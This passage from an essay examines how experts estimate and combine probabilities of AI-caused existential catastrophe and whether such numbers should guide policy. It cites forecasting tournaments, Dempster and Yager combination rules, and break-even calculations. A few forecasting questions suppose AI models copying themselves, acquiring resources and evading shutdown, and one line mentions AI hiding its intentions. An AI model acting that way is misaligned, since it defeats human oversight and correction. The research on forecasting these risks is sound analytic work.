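The footnote and the formula can be reconciled if we start at 50% and multiply the odds by $C/N$. But then a little evidence changes a person's probability as much as a lot of evidence in the same ratio. The last triplet in the table is stranger still, because someone with some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance gets a probability of 100%. Lohn suggests that people with this triplet may be reporting Belief when they say "probability". That is possible, but then his formula can't turn their triplet into a sensible probability.

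The results can also depend on how an analyst translates an expert's answer. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and the other 20% confident. The analyst must decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

If the remainders are ignorance, the experts have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against. Their combined Belief is everything except the case in which neither has anything to report:

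$$1-0.85\times0.80=0.32.$$

If the two experts put weights of 0.15 and 0.20 on catastrophe and all their remaining weight on no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of $0.15\times0.20=0.03$ and on no catastrophe with a weight of $0.85\times0.80=0.68$. The other 0.29 is conflict between them. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of $0.03/0.71\approx0.042$. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead. Lohn also tries a compromise in which the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable.

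| What the analyst does with the remainders | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Counts them as certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Counts them as certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Treats each expert as 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Treats each expert as 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

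The same two answers can therefore give a Belief of 0.32 or 0.042, nearly eight times lower. Lohn recommends asking experts directly about their ignorance, which would avoid this guess. But most published estimates came from people who were never asked, so an analyst who wants to convert those estimates has to guess.

The 0.042 is also lower than either expert's figure, because the calculation assumes that both experts started at 50% and lowered their estimates on independent evidence. If both had instead started at 10%, their answers would reflect evidence for a catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would combine them to about 28%.

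Real experts on AI mostly read the same papers, so treating them as independent is usually wrong. For experts who have assessed the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which here means taking the geometric mean of each part of their triplets and rescaling. The combined Belief is about 0.17 whether the remainders are ignorance or certainty against, but Plausibility is 1 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

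Lohn acknowledges that rules for combining evidence can have paradoxical results. Suppose one expert gives extinction 99% and permanent collapse 1%, while another gives survival without catastrophe 99% and permanent collapse 1%. Collapse is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Multiplying ordinary probabilities does the same, because each expert has ruled out the outcome the other thinks most likely. Yager's rule instead assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which seems much closer to the truth.

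A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure ignorance about AI. Our ignorance about the die is 3/6 because we know it has six sides and we haven't seen three of them. If we see one more side, our ignorance falls to 2/6. Lohn suggests asking an expert what fraction of the necessary information she has, but for AI nobody can say how much information is necessary. An answer of 0.996 could be as much of a guess as a probability of 25%.

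Lohn grants that accurate answers are no easier to get for Belief and Plausibility than for probability. Analysts have more practice with probabilities, so their answers about the new quantities might even be worse. But he thinks it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claim is true, as it can be with witnesses in court. His main aim is clearer communication, and for that policymakers need only ask, in addition to the usual question, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

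Those questions are worth asking even if nobody turns the answers into triplets, because they distinguish an expert who sees strong arguments on both sides from one who sees hardly any on either. British confidence ratings can't show that difference, since they give the evidence one overall grade. Publishing Plausibility as a number is riskier. Lohn expects that some of the figures will be alarmingly high and may motivate stronger policies, but a Plausibility of 0.997 means only that there is almost no evidence against a claim. Someone who knows equally little about whether AI will end poverty should give that a Plausibility close to 1 as well.

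## Do explicit numbers help people to find and settle disagreements?

Lohn proposed his extra numbers mainly to help experts and policymakers understand each other. Defenders of headline estimates think even a single number provides much of this benefit. Other people can contradict it, break it into parts and track how it changes, which is hard to do with a phrase.

Suppose two people tell a committee that AI poses a real risk of ending humanity. They appear to agree until someone asks for figures, and one says 0.1% and the other 25%. These were the starting medians of two groups of forecasters in a 2023 study. The group with the lower median did not think it was dismissing the danger, and one of its members wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

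Exposing a disagreement does not end it, and the evidence that numbers help is much better for the first than for the second.

### Finding out where people disagree

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people at recent hearings and workshops on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big they think it is. If they had a published set of probabilities, they could say that they were much more or less worried than its authors, and what those authors had missed. He compared this to inflation, where economists can see how expectations change because they have surveyed professional forecasters regularly since the 1960s.

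The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares shows that people can agree on a statement about a risk while disagreeing about how large the risk is. Before a talk, 93% of the 89 attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But 57% of them put the risk at 40% or more, while the rest put it lower.

Separate figures for separate hazards also show where people disagree. Ord gave a figure for AI, so Fodor could reply with one 200 times lower, and readers could see which part of the total he disputed. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* adds that correcting someone else's flawed model is much easier than building one from scratch. A reader who can see the steps in another person's estimate can substitute her own probabilities and find which step accounts for the difference.

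Tracking changes in a forecast works best when the outcome is known soon. In late January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". The crowd's forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the XPT's figures because a repeat of the tournament might produce different ones. Defenders reply that estimates should change when the evidence does. But we can learn something about the evidence from a change only if similar people answered the same question, and even then we have to ask them why their estimates changed.

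### Paying people to persuade each other

The XPT was a good test of whether people can settle such disagreements, because its organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI halved, to 3%, but the superforecasters' median also fell slightly, away from the experts' view. The experts' median was about 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about eight times at the end. Because so many experts dropped out, some of the fall in their median could reflect who stayed rather than changed minds.

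Some readers of the results suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 22-person study mentioned earlier. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than 1% in the XPT, and 11 people whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. They found the second group mostly through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

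The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They debated in writing and in one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. They also had to summarise each other's views, and both groups did this well. For example, the concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' arguments that killing everybody is very hard and that many things would have to go wrong at once.

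The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the sceptics' highest estimate (2%) was still below the concerned group's lowest (2.4%).

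In other fields, people who test rival theories together also seldom give up their own. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a bit. Those scholars could run experiments, which is impossible for human extinction.

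### What the numbers revealed

The collaboration was much better at identifying what the disagreement was about. The table shows the two groups' median answers. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. "Bad outcomes" means that AI causes extinction, the loss of half the population, or a large fall in human well-being.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
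|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100, but people do not deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| A bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
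| A bad outcome at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics expected powerful AI and did not trust people to handle it safely forever, though an observer without these figures might have guessed otherwise. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. However, the near-agreement over 1,000 years comes partly from combining different outcomes, since a fall in well-being is much less final than extinction.

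The numbers also revealed a disagreement within the groups. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked what such growth would mean for the risk, ten of the 22 participants thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference. Some took rapid growth as a sign that people could control very capable AI, and others as a sign of dangerous AI to come. Agreeing on a growth forecast would therefore not resolve the disagreement about risk.

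Some of the remaining differences had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first. A probability can summarise the effect of such an outlook, but it does not give anyone a reason to change it.

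### Can the next few years narrow the gap?

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions whose answers might change people's estimates, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. The best question for narrowing the disagreement between the groups was whether, by the end of 2030, an independent testing organisation such as METR would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

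Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic and a concerned participant, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

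Blake and Yael are 22.7 percentage points apart. If the testers find these abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes. If they don't, the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Using a compromise probability of 22% that the testers find them, the average gap is 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5%.

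We can't expect the gap to shrink much, because people can't expect their own credences to rise or fall on balance. Suppose two people give a near-term event the same probability $c$, and let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the gaps between their estimates if it happens and if it does not. Then

$$c\,g_1+(1-c)\,g_0=\text{today's gap},$$

so on average the answer brings them no closer together. (If they would swap places in one of the two cases, the average gap is even larger than today's.) They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Yael, using her own 31.5%, expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake, using 15%, expects it to fall to 20.9. All of the expected narrowing comes from the difference between their two forecasts.

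People who agree about the next few years therefore cannot expect those years to settle a disagreement about the century. Events before 2030 might still settle it. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how several surprising events together would change people's estimates, and the 5% is only an average for one question.

### Searching for better questions

A conditional tree is a way to find more informative questions. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that are reasonably likely and would greatly change that estimate. The expert can arrange these events in sequence, for instance by saying how much an event by 2050 would matter if another event had already happened by 2030.

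To see how informative one question is, take an example from Rosenberg and colleagues. Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. Under the logarithmic score, her expected penalty at present is

$$-0.2\ln 0.2-0.8\ln 0.8\approx 0.500.$$

If she learns the answer first, her expected penalty is about 0.593 when AI does behave this way and 0.434 when it does not. The average is

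$$0.35\times0.593+0.65\times0.434\approx0.490.$$

A perfect question, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, would reduce her penalty to zero. This one reduces it by about 2%, which is similar to the best questions that the concerned group found.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers to these questions would change their views. Nine of the 13 questions chosen for comparison were more informative than any of ten popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The most informative was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. By the superforecasters' estimates, the answer would move them 6.3% of the way to certainty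 on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

This is encouraging, but eight people is a very small sample, and they were all fairly sceptical about extinction from AI. The scores record how much people *expect* to change their minds. We won't know whether they do until the events happen or the deadlines pass, and McCaslin and colleagues propose to start checking in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative events alongside extinction itself, so anyone can see whether the estimates move together.

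### Anchors, badges and distraction

Published numbers could also make disagreements worse. They may act as anchors, so that people who have read Ord's one in six stay close to it when they make their own estimates. Many people in Aird's database had probably seen each other's figures. But nobody seems to have tested whether published estimates of existential risk anchor people, for example by showing one in six to some and one in 2,000 to others before asking for their own estimates. In the XPT and the adversarial collaboration, people saw the other side's numbers for weeks and barely moved towards them. People with settled views may therefore be hard to anchor, though newcomers may be easier.

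Another worry is that people state a number to show which group they belong to. Each group in the collaboration did find its own side's opinions more informative than almost anything else that could happen by 2030. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known researchers in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs.

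This is good evidence that people rely on those they already trust, but it does not show that they choose numbers to fit in. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among their peers as a sign of important new information. The researchers also chose the groups for their opposing views, so the gap between the groups is not evidence of what caused those views. They published the forecasts under pseudonyms, which gave participants less reason to impress outsiders, although participants still had to face one another on calls.

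The third worry is that people argue about the number and neglect the reasons for it. The participants summarized each other's arguments accurately, which counts against this, but moderators had helped to keep them on the subject, which nobody does in a public debate. Even here, there was a small sign of the problem in the 33 short forecasts, where participants spent about ten minutes on each and gave only brief reasons. The typical member of each group found six of the questions irrelevant to the risk, and the researchers had little evidence of why. Karger similarly concedes that earlier forecasting tournaments did not examine the quality of people's explanations, and that a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number".

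Researchers can also look for the source of a disagreement without using probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals. This method might have uncovered the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments just as well, but it would have been harder to use it to show that the same sceptics gave bad outcomes from AI a 30% chance over 1,000 years. Neither the XPT nor the adversarial collaboration had a comparison group that debated without numbers, so we can't tell whether the numbers made people more or less willing to change their minds.

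## Should these numbers guide spending and policy?

People who can't agree on the size of a risk may still have to decide together what to do about it. An expected value calculation can show which of their disagreements affect the decision. To find the expected value of an action, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 10% chance of losing \$1,000 has an expected value of minus \$100. In such a calculation, an estimate of existential risk is the probability of an enormous loss.

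### When a disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a government can spend \$1 billion on a measure that would cut the risk of human extinction this century by 1% of its size, so that a risk of 10% would fall to 9.9%. It counts only the 8 billion people alive today and values each life at \$1 million. If the risk is $r$, the expected benefit in dollars is

$$r\times 0.01\times(8\times10^9)\times10^6=8\times10^{13}\,r.$$

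This equals the \$1 billion cost when $r$ is 1 in 80,000, so the measure is worth buying if the risk is higher.

| Risk of extinction | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | \$13.3 trillion | \$13,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | \$80 billion | \$80 |
| 1 in 80,000 | \$1 billion | \$1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | \$80 million | \$0.08 |

An adviser who puts the risk at 1 in 6 and another who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should both support the measure, but one who puts it at 1 in a million should oppose it. If advisers are split between the two lower estimates, the decision depends on which is right.

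The 1% is also a judgement, because nobody has measured how much any policy reduces the risk of extinction. If the measure cuts the risk by only 0.01% of its size, the break-even risk rises to 1 in 800, and the advisers who say 1 in 6 and 1 in 1,000 no longer agree. At these values, the measure has to lower the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 8 million, whatever the initial risk.

A policy can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Suppose a \$1 billion policy has a 51% chance of cutting the risk by 1% of its size and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average cut is 0.02%, and the policy breaks even if the risk is 1 in 1,600. If the chances are even, the policy has no expected benefit,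 however large the risk is. The chance that a policy helps may therefore matter more than whether the risk is 5% or 20%.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing to deflect them. To value a precaution, we need to know what the risk would be without it. Ord's estimate of one in six already allows for people taking these risks more seriously in future, so a government that uses it to decide whether to take precautions may undervalue them.

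When money is short, a measure has to do more than pass the break-even test. Suppose the government can afford only one of two measures, one against AI risk and one against engineered pandemics, and each would cut the risk it targets by a hundredth. Ord puts the AI risk at one in ten and the pandemic risk at one in thirty, so on his figures the AI measure does three times as much good. If we replace his AI figure with Fodor's 0.05%, the pandemic measure does about 67 times as much good. Both measures pass the test with either figure, but the choice between them depends on which figure is used.

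### Three uses of a probability

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish three uses of probability claims, which need different degrees of accuracy. Calculating the expected benefit of a measure or the price of an insurance policy requires a numerical probability. To set priorities, it may be enough to know that one catastrophe is more likely than another. To coordinate, people need only a figure that everyone will accept for now, so that they can get on with other work. In the \$1 billion example, a committee could agree that the risk is at least 1 in 10,000 and go ahead, even if none of its members considered that the best estimate.

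Governments choose between measures, so a ranking of risks is of limited use to them. Lowering a risk from 0.1% to 0.05% prevents as much expected harm as lowering one from 10% to 9.95%. Governments may do better to spend money on the smaller risk if somebody knows how to reduce it.

Rowe and Beard also warn that people take numbers made for one purpose and use them for another. An author may publish a probability to draw attention to a problem or, as in the *Stern Review*, to decide how much weight to give future people. Such a figure may be good enough for its original purpose but too rough for dividing up a budget.

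Rowe and Beard think officials should pay attention to a risk when the upper limit of its estimated probability is high. Officials may instead ignore the risk if the range is wide, concluding that nobody knows anything. One study Rowe and Beard cite put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence, and they argue that an upper limit as high as 7% is itself a reason to pay attention. That is sensible for nuclear war, because the weapons exist and several crises have come close to it. As a general rule, however, it would direct the most attention to the hazards we know least about, because their upper limits are highest.

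### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find forecasts of existential risk helpful. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, because a state owes its citizens an explanation for what it makes them do. They hold that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Some people and companies would lose a great deal from it. Officials would have to give them a reason, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% would be a weak one.

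Break-even analysis makes the explanation easier in some cases. To defend the \$1 billion measure, officials have to show that it would work and that the risk is above 1 in 80,000, and they can give their reasons for both in public. They don't have to show that the risk is one in six. But suppose a ban on some kinds of AI research would cost \$1 trillion and also cut the risk by 1% of its size. The break-even risk would then be 1 in 80, or 1.25%. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI is below that, at 0.38%, and the experts' is above it, at 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against the most expensive policies, because to defend those, officials would have to say which forecasters are right.

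The main reply to the objection is that doing nothing also implies a judgment about the probability. A government that accepts the other figures in the example but refuses to spend the \$1 billion is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 80,000, even if it calls the risk unquantifiable. A government might also refuse for other reasons, such as a better use for the money or doubts about the 1%.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a similar point, asking how anyone can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought governments should also make sure their policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.

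Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of justifying estimates falls on the people who want to restrict freedom. This is a consistent view about what governments owe their citizens. It is a reason not to impose a ban, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and it is a weaker objection to funding research than to prohibiting an activity.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. If the government in the example counts a trillion future lives instead of 8 billion present ones, the break-even risk falls to 1 in 10 million, and even the adviser who says one in a million should support the measure. If it counts enough future people, almost any probability above zero would justify the measure, including a made-up one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in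 God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

Defenders can fairly answer that headline estimates are not tiny and that the original example counted only people alive today, but this addresses only the size of the risk. A single measure may change the probability of extinction by only one in several million, and there is rarely good evidence for so small an effect. The decision whether to adopt it can therefore still depend on a made-up number, even for someone who is sure that the risk is large.

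In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, proposed pulling every estimate towards what we expected before we saw it (our prior), and pulling it further if the evidence for it is weak. The website BeerAdvocate did something similar with its readers' ratings by treating each beer as if it had ten extra reviews with the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews would get about 3.97, while one with a hundred would get 4.88.

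For the value of a charity or a policy, Karnofsky suggests a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let our prior have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $X$ be an estimate whose error is also normal, with standard deviation $s$. The adjusted estimate is the average of $\mu$ and $X$, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

$$\frac{\mu/\sigma^2+X/s^2}{1/\sigma^2+1/s^2}.$$

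Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a measure is worth 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If it is 10, as large as the estimate, the adjusted value is $10/101$, or about 0.1. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so a more extravagant claim has a lower adjusted value. This answers "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic unless he gets \$10, because he gains nothing by making the threat bigger.

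Ord replied in the comments that rough estimates need adjusting, but that this is a reason to calculate expected value properly, not to abandon it. He also thought the normal distribution was wrong for cases like the mugging. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, the chance that a given measure is worth 10 or more is about one in $10^{23}$, so the formula practically rules out exceptional measures before anyone looks at the evidence.

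Other priors give very different results. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing, and a rough test passes every good proposal and a tenth of the worthless ones. A proposal that passes has about a 1% chance of being good, so its expected value is about 10. That is a hundredth of the 1,000 its supporters claim, but ten times the value of the average proposal. If instead one proposal in a million is worth a million, the expected value after passing is still about 10, so with these priors a larger claim doesn't lower a proposal's expected value.

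How widely we expect values to vary also matters. Another commenter, David Barry, showed this using a published estimate that one kind of health charity saves a life for \$100. He assumed that this figure belonged among the best 5% of such charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about \$260 if the middle 95% differ by a factor of 10, and for about \$4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

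We can apply the same formula to the logarithm of a risk. As the prior, we can use the 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction per century that Laplace's rule gives for the whole history of our species. We treat Ord's one in six as an estimate of the same event, with an error whose standard deviation is three times the prior's. His figure then gets a tenth of the weight, and the result is about 1 in 1,600, which still makes the \$1 billion measure worth 50 times its cost. If the prior is 1 in 10 million, the result is about 1 in 2.4 million, and the measure is worth less than it costs. Choosing a prior therefore raises the problem of the reference class again. GiveWell admits that reference classes are debatable, and Karnofsky trusts his intuition more than a formula that leaves out most of what he knows.

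### Deciding without a single number

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for problems where people cannot agree on the probabilities. Analysts simulate many possible futures on a computer and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this kind of rule "robust satisficing". We first decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

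*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes how Robalino and Lempert used the method on climate policy. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two, starting from 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. In each future, they measured how far each policy fell short of the best of the three. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and, for example, they learned about new technologies by adopting them.

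Mogensen and Thorstad explain one advantage of looking for a good enough policy, instead of the best one, by comparing possible probability assignments to voters. Suppose 60% of the voters favour a combined policy and 40% favour the tax. If we add a second, slightly different combined policy and the 60% split evenly between the two, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each. This can't happen if each voter approves every policy that is good enough, because most supporters of one combined policy would approve the other too.

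Analysts who compare policies by counting the futures in which each succeeds are still making judgements of likelihood. Suppose a cautious policy is good enough only when AI is very dangerous, and a relaxed policy is good enough only when it isn't. If analysts simulate nine futures with safe AI and one with dangerous AI, the relaxed policy succeeds in 90% of them. If they then split the dangerous future into ten versions, the relaxed policy succeeds in only 9 of 19 and the cautious one does better, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

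Mogensen and Thorstad see the same difficulty, because counting futures seems to amount to giving each one an equal probability. They suggest that analysts may avoid it if they instead compare policies across a set of probability assignments, as people with imprecise credences do. If no assignment in the set is the single correct one, the share that favours a policy isn't a probability. This answer doesn't help analysts who count futures, because exactly one of the possible futures will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad add that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made by this method. Forecasts of extinction also lack a track record.

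Precautionary rules are based on the worst that could happen. Under one of them, maximin, we choose the option with the best worst case. We can't use it to rank the options if extinction is possible whatever we do, because every option then has the same worst case. Under another, minimax regret, we choose the option that minimizes the most we could regret. If the government pays for the \$1 billion measure and it turns out to be unnecessary, the money is wasted. If the government refuses it and it would have prevented extinction, 8 billion people die. The rule therefore favours the measure, and would favour an equally expensive defence against alien invasion for the same reason. To avoid that, somebody has to decide which dangers are too unlikely to consider.

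Cosmos Institute lists several ways institutions act without a probability. They can fund a portfolio of different approaches, start with the cheapest reversible steps, set thresholds for harm that would trigger a stronger response, or demand visible progress before they spend more. These are good habits, and a government that follows them will lose less if its estimates are wrong.

Policies that avoid stating probabilities still depend on rough judgements about likelihood. A government that divides its money equally between asteroids and AI treats the two risks alike, although Ord thinks AI is 100,000 times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Starting with small, reversible steps makes sense only if there will probably be time to take larger ones. Waiting until a threshold is crossed makes sense to somebody who expects a warning before any catastrophe, but not to somebody who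 expects AI systems to hide their intentions until it is too late. Both may refuse to state a number, but they disagree about how likely a warning is.

### How governments treat hazards they cannot quantify

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND researchers carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards but gives probabilities for only some of them.

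| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 300 metres wide | About once every 100,000 years |
| Supervolcanic eruption | About once every 15,000 years |
| Global warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war in the 21st century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| Catastrophe involving AI | "Deeply uncertain" |

Willis and colleagues do not focus on probabilities because the evidence for many of the hazards is sparse, and they doubt that even a careful survey of experts would help with very new or poorly understood ones. They also think that ranking such different hazards by one number would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they describe how each catastrophe could happen, which parts of the process people understand, and where somebody could intervene.

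This is useful for finding possible measures, but it doesn't show which are worth their cost. One option for AI is to pause development until safety protocols exist, and a government couldn't tell from the assessment whether a pause is worthwhile. Willis and colleagues also judge likelihood, concluding that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. They recommend research on the hazards with the weakest evidence and detailed plans for those with better evidence, which is reasonable if the research can be finished before a catastrophe happens.

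Britain puts numbers on far more of its risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a list of 95 risks, each in one of five probability bands from below 0.2% to above 25%. The bands give the chance of a malicious act within two years, or of any other event within five. The government puts a future pandemic from an unknown disease in the 5–25% band, although Cosmos Institute says that governments prepare for pandemics without a big round number for the chance of the next one.

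AI has no band of its own in the register. The UK government classes it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency, and assesses it separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes probabilities as "less effective" for such problems and uses scenarios and maps of how one risk affects another. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis, replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

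The register's probability scale would have room for such a scenario. At a constant rate, Ord's estimate of one in ten per century for AI is about 0.5% every five years, which falls in the 0.2–1% band. The harm scale is a bigger obstacle, because a national power cut already gets the highest score, 5, and human extinction could score no higher. The register also covers only the worst *plausible* version of each risk and leaves out "highly unlikely extremes". Officials must therefore judge what is too unlikely before they assign any band, and the events they leave out may be the ones that matter most for existential risk.

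Because officials can't predict exactly how an emergency will unfold, the UK government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. Its national stockpiles and teams of experts would be useful in a pandemic, a flood or a long power cut. But nobody can recover from extinction, so the government has to rely on preventing it, and prevention depends much more on the cause. Willis and colleagues list response and recovery measures for most of their six hazards, but for AI they write "not applicable" because the ways a catastrophe could happen are too uncertain.
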